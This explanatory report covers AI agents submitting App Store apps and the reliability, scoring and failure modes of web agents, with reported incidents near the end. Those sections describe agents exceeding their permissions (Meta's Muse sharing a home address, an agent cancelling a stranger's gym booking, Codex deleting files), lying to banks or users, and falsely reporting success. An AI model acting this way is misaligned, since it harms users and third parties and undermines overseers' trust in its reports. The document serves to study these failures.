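Codex used the website for the OurDays listing, but it could have done much of that work through Apple's API. Apple's *Automate your workflow with the App Store Connect API* lists tasks that developers can automate, including descriptions, screenshots, pricing, submission for review and the release of approved apps.

| Step | Possible through the API? | Other routes |
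|---|---|---|
| Sign agreements | Not among the areas Apple lists | Website |
| Create the app record | No | Website or Xcode |
| Upload a build | Yes | Xcode or Transporter, Apple's upload program |
| Fill in the listing and add screenshots | Yes | Website |
| Set prices and countries | Yes, with a possible exception for a new app's first countries | Website |
| Answer the age-rating questions | Yes | Website |
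| Answer the App Privacy questions | No | Website |
| Submit for review and release | Yes | Website |

Apple tells developers not to use the API to create apps and to use the website instead. According to Apple's *Add a new app*, nobody can create an app record until the Account Holder, who has the highest authority over the account, has signed the latest agreement.

The evidence on App Privacy comes from people who build tools for agents. *pkg:apple asc mcp*, a package of 158 tools for managing apps, no longer includes privacy functions because the public API does not contain that data. *asc submission health*, a set of instructions for agents, warns that the API cannot confirm whether a developer has published the privacy answers. An agent using only the API could therefore prepare the rest of a submission without being able to tell whether the privacy section was finished.

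Apple's documentation is inconsistent about uploading builds. *Apps* says that the API does not accept them directly, but *Builds* lists an API resource for uploading them. *Builds* appears to be the current page. An agent that read only *Apps* would open Xcode unnecessarily. That mistake is minor, but a similar mistake about a legal declaration would matter more.

Some tools also use "submit" for a step that comes before pressing "Submit for Review". Expo makes app-building tools, and its *Submit to the Apple App Store* documents a command, `eas submit`, that sends a build to App Store Connect. An `--auto-submit` option does this as soon as the build is ready. An agent asked to submit an app could run this command successfully and report the job done while the listing is still empty.

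How tasks are split between Apple's API and its website gives developers little protection. A program with the right API key can submit an app and release it after approval without opening a web page where a person might notice. Creating an empty app record commits the developer to much less, yet it requires the website or Xcode. Apple's *App Store Connect API* warns that changes made through the API affect the live data developers use for distribution, so a trial run on a real app changes that data too.

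Some tools add their own stopping point before an app is submitted for review. *App-store-connect-cli-skills asc-release-flow* describes one command that checks whether a version is ready, without changing anything, and another that prepares the version in App Store Connect but leaves it to a person to submit it for review.

### A community skill for creating the record

The API cannot create an app record, so developers have written instructions for agents to do it in a browser. An instruction file that an agent loads for a particular job is called a skill. One skill, *asc app create (UI automation)*, covers Apple's "New App" form. Its page in the skills.sh directory, *asc-app-create-ui*, shows about 7,200 installs since February 2026, though installing the skill does not mean using it to create an app.

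Before opening the form, the agent uses the API to register the bundle ID and check that no record exists for it. The developer signs in. The agent then fills in the form under four safeguards:

- It works only in a visible browser session, so the developer can watch and step in.
- It never exports or stores cookies, the small files that keep a user signed in. Anyone who obtained a copy might be able to use the account.
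- It pauses for confirmation before clicking "Create".
- It does not click "Create" again automatically after a failure, because an error message does not prove that the first click had no effect.

If the agent cannot find a field or button, it has to stop, take a screenshot and report the last step it completed. The developer then looks for red outlines or messages on the page. If the click succeeds, the agent waits for the new app's page and checks the record through the API. The API record is better evidence than the browser alone because it shows what Apple has stored.

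Much of the skill deals with quirks of the form, any of which could stop an agent, though a developer would barely notice most of them. The "New App" button opens a menu containing another "New App", and the list of bundle IDs takes time to load. An invisible layer can intercept clicks on the options for user access. If an agent enters text all at once, the form may not register it, and "Create" stays disabled until the agent retypes some of it one character at a time.

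The user access field also needs more careful handling than the skill describes. It offers Limited Access or Full Access, and "Create" stays disabled until the agent picks one, so an agent could pick either just to enable the button. The skill does list this choice among the inputs the agent should know before it starts, and the developer should supply it.

The pause before "Create" applies only to "standalone scripts", and according to a note at the end of the skill, signing in should be the only manual step. An agent working in a conversation could therefore reasonably conclude that it need not pause. The summary on skills.sh omits this limit and describes the safeguards as enforced. But they are written instructions, so unless the harness also blocks the click, they work only if the model follows them.

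### When the form changed in August 2026

On August 21, 2026, a developer with more than twenty iPhone and Mac apps tried to release a bug fix through an automated process. Apple's API returned a "not in valid state" error for the version. According to the developer's account, *App Store Connect Release Blocked by New Required Fields* (2026), the website gave the actual reason: the new social media question had no answer, and the contact details for reviewers, previously optional, were now required. The release tool could not recover even after the developer filled in both, so the developer finished the release by hand.

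The other apps had the same problem. The developer connected an agent to Chrome and planned to have it click through each app's pages and inspect them. Instead, the agent worked out which requests the website sends to Apple and repeated them from a script, without using the pages. One of the resulting scripts lists the apps with missing information without changing anything.

The developer had not expected that fixing those apps would require a new version entry for each one, even though there was no new build to release. The fields could only be edited while a new version was in preparation. Developers in *New age ratings update*, a thread on Apple's forum, had run into the same restriction during an earlier change to the age-rating form.

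The developer was satisfied with the result and published a script for others to reuse. Using a script was probably much faster than opening the pages for more than twenty apps, but it meant the developer couldn't see each change as the agent made it. A visible browser session, the first safeguard in the community skill, would not have helped, because there was little to see. An instruction to use only the visible controls might have kept the agent clicking through the pages as planned, but a harness that blocked scripts would have been more reliable.

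The shortcut also makes it easy to treat the task as filling in blanks. The published script checks whether an app has a social media answer, but not whether the answer is right. The correct answer may be "no" for all of a developer's apps, but each answer is a separate attestation about one product.

Apple's developer news page *Siri AI is now open to all developers* had announced that the social media answers would become compulsory in September, but this developer was blocked in August. It is unclear from the account whether Apple enforced the requirement early or the missing contact details alone caused the failure. Either way, a release process that waited for the announced date would not have been ready.

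The form has changed again since then. According to Releasebot's *App Store Connect Updates & Release Notes*, Apple moved several compliance documents to a new page on November 16, so instructions that send an agent to the old location are out of date. Three days later, Apple added questions about shared location and about dating and relationships. Developers must answer them when they next update an app, and for all apps by January 12, 2027.

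The dating question is hard to answer for OurDays, which one of the publisher's guides calls a weekend-planning app and the other calls a couples calendar. Apple's category covers features that enable dating or relationship connections between real people, and it carries a minimum rating of 18+. A calendar for two people who are already together probably falls outside it. An agent that gave too much weight to the word "couples" could answer yes, and App Store Connect's check for blank fields would not catch the mistake.

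## How often do agents complete web tasks correctly?

In tests, the best current agents complete roughly 70% to 90% of web tasks of moderate length, about the same share as people do. They complete a much smaller share of long tasks in which every detail has to be right.

The most direct evidence on recent models comes from *OS-Omni*, whose first release includes 48 web tasks. GPT-6 Astra completed 42 of them (88%), Gemini 4 Argon completed 39 (81%), and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 34 (71%). People with basic software skills who had never seen the tasks succeeded 76.9% of the time. With only 48 tasks, a score of 42 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 75% to 94%, so GPT-6 Astra may not be better than people.

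Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* compares several models, including newer ones, on OSWorld 2.1, an updated benchmark of long computer tasks with copies of web services such as email and banking. The table shows these results, in percent, beside those from OS-Omni.

| | OSWorld 2.1, with partial credit | OS-Omni web tasks, fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3 | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2 | 70.8 |
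| Gemini 4 Carbon | 81.5 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 81.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5 | 87.5 |
| People | – | 76.9 |

Neither comparison includes GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest model. The models' ranking depends on the test. GPT-6 Astra is last in the first column and first in the second. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows that Anthropic also lists, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 53.9%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 51.4%.

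Scores in the OSWorld column include credit for unfinished tasks, which can raise them considerably. According to Tabbit, a Claude model that appears to be Fable 5.1 scored 77.9% on OSWorld 2.0 with partial credit, but only 41.7% when it had to finish the whole task. Fable 5.2 therefore probably finished far fewer than 89.3% of its tasks. The same caution applies to the 72.6% that OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, since Powerdrill identifies it as a partial-credit score. OpenAI estimates from simulations that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 minutes for the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

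### Task, starting state and verifier

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing agents. Each task has an instruction, a starting state and a verifier that checks the result. One instruction in XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) is to file an expense claim.

The starting state is everything on the computer when the agent begins. For the expense claim, this includes receipts, an inbox, bank records, an earlier claim and a tutorial for an old reimbursement website. The agent must build the claim from these sources, so names, dates and amounts have to agree across them. While the agent works, a new email arrives and changes the task. The records also contain an inconsistency that only the user can explain, so the benchmark provides a simulated user who knows a limited set of facts and answers if asked.

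The verifier scores an attempt by the state of the computer at the end. *OS-Omni* writes this score as R(τ) = g(s_T), where τ is the whole attempt, s_T is the final state, and g is the verifier. The agent can take any route, but harm along the way doesn't affect the score unless the verifier checks for it. *OSWorld 2.0* covers safety in separate reports. After each attempt, the researchers restore the starting state, because otherwise the next agent might find the claim already filed.

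The most common result is a success rate, the share of tasks in which the agent met every requirement. It treats an agent that did nothing the same as one that missed a single detail, so many benchmarks also report partial credit. There are several ways to calculate it. KNOWS, the benchmark that Gill and colleagues built, asks agents to research a topic on the web and produce a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. It divides each task into checkpoints and each checkpoint into individual requirements. Suppose a deck has one checkpoint for the title slide, with two requirements, and one for the other slides, with eight. An agent that meets both of the first and four of the second would get these scores:

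| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Every requirement met | 0% |
| Share of checkpoints fully met | 50% |
| Share of all requirements met | 60% |
| Average share met per checkpoint | 75% |

All four numbers describe the same deck. A reader who sees only "75%" could easily take it for a success rate.

### Copied sites and live sites

Some benchmarks use copies of websites that researchers host, and others use live websites. On a copy, an agent can transfer money or place an order without affecting anyone. The copies in *OS-Omni* include a shop, a bank and a travel service.

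The scores given earlier from the *NorthCUA Technical Report* are for WebArena-Verified, the revised version of WebArena. The largest model, NorthCUA-Pro, completed 583 of 764 single-site tasks (76.3%) and 17 of 48 cross-site tasks (35.4%). *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers on agent failures, reports that the first agents completed about 14% of tasks on the original WebArena, and people about 78%. An open model now scores nearly as high on single-site tasks as people did on the original benchmark, though the two versions are not identical.

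NorthCUA-Pro also completed 73.3% of the tasks that required changing something on a site (274 of 374), almost the same as its overall rate of 73.9%. In 2025, by contrast, Skyvern's *Web Bench*, a test on 452 live sites, found that agents did much worse at logging in, filling out forms and downloading files than at reading. Some pressed "Submit" and reported success when a CAPTCHA had appeared and the form had not gone through. Skyvern sells a browser agent, and its own product came first on these tasks, but the gap appeared for every agent and people checked all the results.

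NorthCUA-Pro's score isn't enough evidence that the gap has closed everywhere. Logins and two-factor codes were among the harder tasks in Web Bench, and researchers host copies of websites partly to avoid the obstacles that automated visitors face on live sites.

However, live tests do not always produce lower scores. Aigazine reports that GPT-5.4 completed 67.3% of tasks on WebArena-Verified but 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web, which uses live sites. Online-Mind2Web tasks are short and each stays on one site, so task difficulty probably affects these scores more than the live setting does. Browser Use, which makes an open-source agent harness, tested models on 100 live tasks and reported in *Claude Fable Sets High Score on BU Bench* that Claude Fable 5 scored 80% and GPT-5.5 scored 68%. The Fable run cost $580.87, or a little over $7 per successful task.

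Researchers who use the live web often avoid the parts of it that cause the most trouble. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CAP*, began with 139 popular sites and removed the 31 that blocked automated access or required a login. Like Gill and colleagues, they also left out purchases and sending emails. These are sensible choices for a test, but because live benchmarks mostly stop before anything that commits the user, they don't fully test a job like submitting an app. Copied sites let an agent log in and submit things, but their forms don't change without warning as those on live sites can.

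### Errors in the scoring

Verifiers make mistakes too. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two AI models reviewed every attempt, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those the models disagreed on. The researchers concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 of those cases the agent had done the task but the verifier rejected its answer, and in the other seven the task was impossible.

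For example, one agent correctly listed five book recommendations on WebArena and still failed. Another had to display a laptop's battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. The error rate varied a lot between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Failures reviewed | Wrong verdicts | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | Verifier rejected valid answers |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 5 | Live sites were broken or blocked the agent |
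| OSWorld | 57 | 10 | Verifier missed valid solutions |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | Verifier rejected valid results |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | – |

WorkArena's verifier checks records and fields in a business database, where it is usually clear what the agent entered. This is encouraging for tests of form filling, but 24 attempts are too few to rule out occasional errors.

If 10.7% of recorded failures were successes, as in this sample, an agent with a published score of 60% would have completed about 64% of the tasks. But Dong and colleagues reviewed only failures, and verifiers also pass work that is wrong, so the true score could be lower than the published one. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the verifier checks only the places along the route, an agent that chose driving directions could pass.

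A program works well for checking an agent's work when only a few results are acceptable. It is much harder to write one that checks whether an email is polite or an image suits a slide. Benchmarks therefore use AI models as judges for some tasks, and these judges may make mistakes.

An expert agreed with 82 of 100 verdicts from Gill and colleagues' verifiers, which combine programs and models. In a separate sample of 100 verdicts in which a model was the judge, agreement was 89%. This suggests that replacing the models with programs would not solve the problem, though it does not show that models are better judges than programs, because the samples were different. Dong and colleagues' two AI reviewers agreed less often. They disagreed on 74 of the 150 attempts, either about the verdict or about the kind of failure. Many of these disagreements may be about the kind of failure, which is harder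 to judge than whether the agent succeeded.

A judge that reads only the agent's final answer may accept a plausible but false claim. In CAP, the judge opens the web pages the agent cites and checks whether they support its claims. *OSWorld 2.0* limits model judges to yes-or-no questions and tests them beforehand on correct and nearly correct results. Their answers count for 11.53% of the total score.

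Even a fairly accurate verifier can distort an all-or-nothing score. A KNOWS task has about 25 requirements on average. If the verifier wrongly rejected just 2% of the requirements an agent had met, each independently, perfect work would pass only about 60% of the time (0.98^25 ≈ 0.60). The researchers made sure their own finished versions passed every check, but a correct version that looks different from theirs may still fail.

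### The harder tests of 2026

Several 2026 benchmarks use longer tasks and strict scoring, and their results look much worse than those at the start of this section. One of them, CAP, has 420 tasks across 108 live sites. In one task, a laptop shopper filters models at Best Buy, compares stock at Amazon and Target, looks for repeated complaints in the reviews and watches video reviews on YouTube. The average task requires seven complex actions, such as dragging a map, and four steps that depend on reading something visual, such as a chart.

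Xu and colleagues tested eight agents on 198 of the tasks. The best, Manus, fully completed 8%. Fellou completed 7% and Comet 6%, while the open-source Browser Use harness completed 5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.9% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 2% with GPT-5. Several of the researchers were affiliated with Fellou's maker. The study used the versions of the commercial products available in November and December 2025, so the results are out of date.

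Twelve computer science students attempted the tasks with a time limit of one hour each and fully completed only 10%. The difference between them and Manus was about four tasks. An agent or a person succeeded only by meeting every requirement, including the format of the answer, and the students usually failed because they overlooked one. With partial credit, Comet scored 48% and the students 35%. CAP therefore seems to measure thoroughness under a very strict marking scheme more than the ability to use websites.

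KNOWS is strict in the same way. The researchers estimate that its 110 tasks take a person more than two hours on average. Comet, running Claude Opus 4.7, fully completed three of them (2.7%), all document tasks. The other agents, ChatGPT Atlas and a research harness running GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or DeepSeek V4 Pro, fully completed none.

Partial credit was misleading here too. Comet met 64.7% of all requirements, but many of its results were useless. One slide deck met 59% of its requirements but was too messy to present. The harness also made a large difference, since Claude Opus 4.7 met only 39.1% of requirements in the research harness. Some of Comet's advantage could come from the verifiers, which Gill and colleagues finished by correcting the problems they found when scoring Comet's work.

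*OSWorld 2.0* has 108 tasks, which take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8 did best among the models in the original study, fully completing 20.6% of tasks and earning a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 levelled off at about 13% but used less than a fifth as many tokens. Odysseys, another 2026 benchmark, also contains long tasks across several sites. Dong and colleagues cite it as part of a move towards graded scoring and judges that examine the whole attempt.

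| Benchmark | Newest models tested | Best agent, full completion | Same agent, partial credit | People, full completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | Mostly products from late 2025 | 8.0% | 23.0% | 10.0% |
| KNOWS | Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 | 2.7% | 64.7% | – |
| OSWorld 2.0, original study | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 20.6% | 54.8% | – |
| OS-Omni, all platforms | Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon | 68.5% | – | 77.3% |

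Only the last row covers models close to the current ones. If Tabbit's reported 41.7% is correct, the best full-completion score on OSWorld 2.0 roughly doubled within months of the original study. Newer models would probably also do better on CAP and KNOWS, but nobody can say by how much without rerunning the tests.

### Why long tasks fail more often

Agents fail long tasks more often than short ones partly because each additional step is another chance to make an error. If a task has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the probability that all of them succeed is p^n. With 50 steps and 99% reliability per step, that is 0.99^50, or about 0.61, so the agent would fail almost four tasks in ten.

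| Reliability of each step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | almost 0% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 74% |

Claude Opus 4.7 made an average of 318 tool calls per task on OSWorld 2.0, so the last column is realistic. Small improvements in per-step reliability have a large effect on long tasks. An increase from 99% to 99.9% raises the success rate from 90% to 99% on a ten-step task, and from 5% to 74% on a 300-step task.

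The formula assumes that any mistake ruins the task, which is often untrue. In the earlier support-address example, the agent typed an incomplete address, read the error message and corrected it. If an agent corrects a share r of its mistakes, the effective reliability of a step is p + (1 − p)r. With p at 99% and r at 80%, this comes to 99.8%, and the success rate over 50 steps rises from 61% to about 90%.

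Recovery depends on the agent noticing its mistake, and web pages accept many wrong answers without showing an error. It also depends on the mistake being reversible, which the formula does not include. Agents also seem to put little effort into recovery. In *OSWorld 2.0*, they spent less than 7% of their budget on finding and fixing their own errors.

The assumption of independence is just as doubtful. Tasks on OSWorld 2.0 have about 27 checkpoints, and Claude Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8%. If it had passed each checkpoint independently with that probability, it would have completed fewer than one task in ten million. It actually completed about one in five, so its errors must have been concentrated in certain tasks.

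When errors cluster like this, calculating the overall success rate from the average reliability per step gives the wrong answer. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half of its 50-step tasks, the easy ones, and is 98% reliable at each step of the other half. Its average reliability is still 99% per step, which would imply a 61% success rate, but it actually completes 68% of tasks. Even that correct figure would mislead a user with a hard task, because the agent completes all the easy tasks and only 36% of the hard ones.

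Errors can also cluster within a task. An agent that picks the wrong customer on the first page may fill in every later field wrongly, and each entry will be consistent with the others. Tasks that cross several sites are especially vulnerable, because the agent uses what it found on the first site to decide what to do on the next.

Reliability may also fall as a task goes on. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a 2025 study in which web agents completed 40% to 50% of short tasks but fewer than 10% of the same tasks when they were part of a longer history of interactions. The necessary information was still in the context window, but the agents lost track of the goal and repeated themselves. The models in that study are now old. The formula doesn't account for this effect because it uses the same reliability for every step.

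The number of steps is only a rough guide to difficulty. Xu and colleagues found high and low scores at every complexity level in CAP. One chart that the agent could not read was enough to cause a low score on an otherwise simple task.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Most published scores measure how often an agent succeeds on a single attempt. A user who wants the same invoice processed every week needs to know how likely the agent is to succeed every time.

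Agentpedia lists a score of 85.0% for Claude Fable 5 on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of shorter desktop tasks, averaged over five runs. Averaging makes the figure steadier, but it conceals how the failures are distributed. Suppose there were 100 tasks, for a total of 500 attempts and 75 failures. Three different agents could have produced that result:

- One fails the same 15 tasks in all five runs. It completes the other 85 tasks every time.
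- One has an 85% chance on every task in every run. It would complete about 44 tasks all five times, because 0.85^5 is 0.44.
- One fails 75 different tasks once each. It completes only 25 tasks every time, but it completes all 100 at least once.

The first agent would be the easiest to work with, because its user could learn which tasks to avoid. The third would be awkward, because every task would look possible and the user could not predict which runs would fail.

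Real agents vary between attempts at the same task. The agent in the NorthCUA training example succeeded in five of eight attempts, but this does not show how common such variation is, because the researchers had picked tasks with mixed results. Xu and colleagues give a margin of two percentage points around Manus's average of 8%, which does not show whether the same tasks succeeded each time.

Researchers seldom repeat their tests, probably partly because the tests are expensive or slow. Five runs of Browser Use's test with Fable 5 would cost about $2,900 at the first run's price. A single run of one agent on KNOWS takes at least ten hours.

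Occasional success is enough for some work. For example, a programmer can ask for five versions of a piece of code and keep the one that passes the tests. But in a study of ten agents cited by Albayaydh and colleagues, extra attempts did not reliably help, partly because the agents could not tell which attempt had worked. Extra attempts can also do damage on the web. Five attempts to book a flight may produce five bookings, so the first attempt has to be right.

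A few successful runs of the same job are only weak evidence that an agent is reliable. An agent that fails one time in five still has a 33% chance of succeeding five times in a row.

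## Which mistakes do agents make, and which cannot be undone?

Some failures do far more harm than others. An agent that gives up on a form wastes a few minutes, but one that submits a wrong answer can cause a problem that nobody notices for months. Agents make both kinds of mistake even when nobody is trying to mislead them. The table groups these unprovoked mistakes by cause, although one failure can have several causes.

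| Mistake | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Misread page | The agent takes a fare without baggage for the full price | The total on the payment page |
| Wrong element | It presses "Delete" in the row below the right one | The name in the confirmation box, or the list afterwards |
| Lost constraint | It books a cheap hotel room but forgets that the user wanted free cancellation | A comparison of the booking with each part of the request |
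| Invented value | It makes up a phone number for a required field | A search for the source of each entry |
| Stale state | It enters a build number that it noted before a newer upload | A fresh look at the page just before submitting |
| Repeated submission | The payment page times out and it presses "Pay" again | The order history |
| Action beyond the request | It buys a product that the user only wanted to compare | The trace, or an unexpected receipt |
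| False report of success | It reports a form as sent while an error message is still on the page | A confirmation number, or the record on the site |

### How these mistakes arise

An agent that lacks the answer to a required question can ask the user or make one up. Albayaydh and colleagues cite a study in which models tended to supply a plausible value instead of asking, probably because their training rewards predicting the next word. An invented phone number passes any check that looks only at its format. The agent may also be unable to explain its choice. Landymore (2026) reports in *AI Agent Can’t Explain* that an agent put 72 eggs in a grocery cart, though the user's list had no eggs, and could not explain why.

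Agents miss requirements mainly on tasks with many of them. In the travel-planning research that Albayaydh and colleagues review, models could often meet each requirement separately but not all of them together. They concentrated on one part of the task or lost track of which requirements they had already met. Websites can make this worse. For example, if changing the dates on a hotel site clears the "free cancellation" filter, an agent that remembers setting the filter may assume it is still on.

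Web pages can also erase what an agent has entered without warning. The developer tthanh2k6, in *What broke when an AI agent drove real websites overnight*, describes a November 2026 test in which an agent had to enter a date on a form. The browser tool typed the date and reported the field as filled, but the page's date picker cleared the field as soon as the focus moved elsewhere, and the form was submitted without a date. The tool now reads the field again after leaving it, retypes the value once if it has changed, and reports the problem. This check doesn't detect a value that was wrong when first entered.

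In the same test, two agents were sharing one Chrome browser when the connecting software mixed up their sessions, and one agent froze for more than 100 seconds. The developer noticed the freeze immediately. The missing date disrupted the test less, but it was visible only in the submitted form.

Repetition is another mistake whose harm depends on the action. Albayaydh and colleagues report that coding agents in long conversations increasingly repeated tool calls that had already failed. If a web agent repeats a search, it loses a few seconds, but if it repeats a payment, it may create a second order. The community skill's rule against automatically clicking "Create" a second time would make sense for payments too.

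### Forms that an agent left unfinished

In *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026) tested an agent on the forms Californians use to exercise their legal right to request the personal data a company holds about them. The agent, GPT-5 in the Browser Use harness, visited the websites of 456 data brokers, companies that trade in such data, but never submitted a request. It had to find each broker's request form, open every part of it and identify dark patterns, which are designs that mislead or obstruct the user.

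The harness marked 95% of the agent's runs as successful on the 100 sites that a person had already worked through by hand, and 89% on the other 356. But some of those runs had stopped early, for instance without opening the next page of a form. The researchers therefore made the agent put any problem that had stopped it into one of six categories, with evidence. They counted each run with such a problem as incomplete, even if the harness had marked it successful. The completion rates fell to 87% and 79%, or 81% overall.

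That left just under 90 incomplete runs, with these causes:

| Cause | Share of incomplete runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automation instability | 26.7% | The browser crashed, the network failed or the run timed out |
| Security barriers | 25.8% | A CAPTCHA or another defence against automated visitors stopped the agent |
| Interaction failures | 24.4% | The agent found the form but did not open all of its fields |
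| Navigation failures | 10.1% | The agent could not find a way to make a request |
| Content format | 7.8% | The instructions were in a format it could not use, such as some PDFs |
| Agent instability | 5.1% | The agent's own plans or records were faulty or incomplete |

Over half of the incomplete runs came from the first two causes, which a better model alone would not remove. The researchers did not try to get past the security barriers and counted those runs as failures.

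The interaction failures are more worrying for anyone who wants an agent to fill in forms. They affected only about one site in twenty, but an agent that has filled in the first page of a form can easily mistake it for the whole form. The breakdown of failures relies on the agent's own account of what went wrong, which could contain errors, although Sun and colleagues found few in their pilot tests.

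The agent could complete a form without understanding the site. On the sites that a person had also examined, it found 91% of the cases in which a broker had added unnecessary steps, but only 41% of those in which the broker had hidden information, for example behind a disguised link or in a section that the user had to expand. An agent that misses a hidden instruction may get no sign that anything is wrong.

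### Bad connections and half-loaded pages

Crashes and timeouts had also caused trouble for older agents. In *WAREX*, Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) placed a program between agents and websites to delay or replace the sites' responses. They tested agents running GPT-4o on three benchmarks: WebArena, REAL (copies of popular sites) and WebVoyager (live sites).

In the network test, the agent waited ten seconds and then got an error page. In the server test, it got a "500" error, which a site sends when something has gone wrong at its end. A person would probably reload the page in both cases. The researchers also repeated the tests with an added instruction to reload the page. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

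| Benchmark | No fault | Network error | Network error, told to reload | Server error | Server error, told to reload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 12.4 | 3.7 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 9.0 |
| REAL | 17.0 | 4.5 | 3.6 | 7.1 | 8.9 |
| WebVoyager | 42.0 | 2.0 | 41.0 | 30.0 | 41.0 |

On WebArena, the agents mostly gave up after a network error and reported tasks as impossible. They averaged about three steps after the error, compared with almost 13 normally. The instruction to reload restored nearly all of the lost performance on WebVoyager but did not help with network errors on REAL, where the difference between 4.5% and 3.6% is a single task.

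These agents were much weaker than current ones, so the percentages are out of date. The problem persisted in 2026, when automation instability was the largest cause of incomplete runs for Sun and colleagues' GPT-5 agent. Reloading is also harmless after a search, but it could send an order again after the agent has pressed "Pay".

Kara and colleagues also delayed page scripts by ten seconds, which left some buttons and images missing or broken. Agents did worse on WebArena and REAL, but their success rate on WebVoyager rose slightly. The effect of a delay depended on the browser software. Agents that used Playwright did noticeably worse once the delay passed five seconds, while the WebVoyager agent, which used Selenium, coped with delays of up to 30 seconds.

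Seeing a page may help an agent notice that the page has not finished loading. On REAL, GPT-4o reloaded pages 46 times and Qwen2.5-VL 37 times, while GPT-OSS, which cannot process images, did so 15 times. But GPT-OSS was also a smaller model, so its lack of vision may not fully explain the difference.

Agents had mixed results with pop-ups in 2025. Kara and colleagues found that agents usually dealt with harmless ones that had a close button. But in *BrowserArena*, Anupam, Brown and colleagues (2025) identified pop-up banners, CAPTCHAs and going directly to a web address as three recurring problems on the live web. They collected 109 tasks from users, gave each to two randomly chosen agents, and asked the users to mark the steps that went wrong. Going directly to an address can save time, but an address the model learned in training may have changed since.

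One of the five models, DeepSeek-R1, could not process images, so it could not identify the banners. It still repeatedly reported closing them. Users ranked this model highest. The ranking is uncertain with so few comparisons, but it suggests that users can prefer an agent that makes false reports.

### What agents have bought, sent and deleted

In the best-known early incident, in 2025, the Washington Post columnist Fowler asked OpenAI's Operator to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He had given it his address and access to his grocery accounts, and it bought the eggs and had them delivered. A similar story appeared in October 2026. A shopper wanted help choosing a replacement for a swimsuit she had returned, and her agent used the refund to order one without the usual confirmation, according to InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти зливають особисті дані та купують без дозволу* (2026).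 That account is second-hand, so it is weaker evidence than Fowler's.

A more serious case involved Muse, a personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Matt Robb, a Toronto technology reviewer, let Muse handle the sale of a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a deal, gave the buyer Robb's home address and arranged a pickup without Robb knowing. When the buyer arrived late at night, Muse messaged him from Robb's account, "Yep, I'm here!"

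Muse's message about being at home was false whatever Robb had authorised, but it is less clear whether Muse exceeded its permissions. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026), written while Meta was still investigating, raises the possibility that Robb had already authorised what Muse did. The Chatbots Behaving Badly blog post *Muse Said He Was Home* adds that Robb had supplied the address as the pickup location and allowed Muse to talk to buyers, but had not agreed to a lower price. According to the post, he later told Muse to stop sharing the address, but it sent the address again when he tested it with friends. If that is right, Muse failed to keep to a restriction its user had just set.

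An agent can also publish information in the wrong place. In October 2026, Grok Bot posted a chief executive's bank balances and spending in his company's Slack, a workplace chat service. Ancell (2026), in *Grok Bot leaks CEO’s bank data across company Slack*, links the leak to several agents sharing one cloud computer, while InternetUA attributes it to confusion between chat names. Someone can delete such a post, but colleagues may already have read it.

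An agent's mistakes sometimes harm someone who never used it. Bonk (2026), in *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*, describes an agent that removed another member from the waiting list for a class. According to ZURB, the user was fourth in line and had asked the agent whether it could move him up, so it cancelled the place of the person at the front. He then asked it to restore the place, but the booking system rejected the attempt.

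Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) relays one user's unconfirmed allegation, which is too little evidence to count as a documented incident. An experiment by the testing company Vals AI was not a real incident either, but it is better evidence of what agents will try. *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that six assistants had to pursue a refund after the 28-day deadline for claims. One messaged a member of parliament's office 50 times, one lied to a bank and one disclosed a relative's illness to five companies. Because the goal was impossible, the assistants should have told the user and stopped.

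Several of these agents may have worked through direct connections to an account instead of a browser. The mistakes would be much the same either way, but the cases can't be treated as a sample of browser failures alone. They also don't show how often such failures happen. They probably overrepresent mistakes that are easy to notice, such as eggs at the door or a stranger outside, because a wrong answer in a form rarely makes news.

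Incidents with coding agents should be counted separately. In July 2026, users of Codex reported that it had deleted files without permission, and one engineer lost a production database. OpenAI confirmed the problem, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI gives warning about potentially disastrous ChatGPT behaviour* (2026), and said it happened most often when users had given Codex control of a computer without protections. A backup can often restore lost files and databases, but it can't undo the disclosure of an address to a buyer.

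### Which mistakes are the worst?

How much a mistake matters depends largely on how soon someone notices it and how much of it they can reverse. The ranking below starts with the worst and is a judgement about typical cases. There are exceptions, since a wrong click on "Delete account" can be worse than an invented middle name.

| | Mistake | When someone would notice | Whether they could undo it |
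|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invented value | Perhaps never, if the site accepts it | They can correct the entry, but other people may already have relied on it |
| 2 | Action beyond the request | Often only after it has taken effect | Purchases sometimes, messages and disclosures hardly ever |
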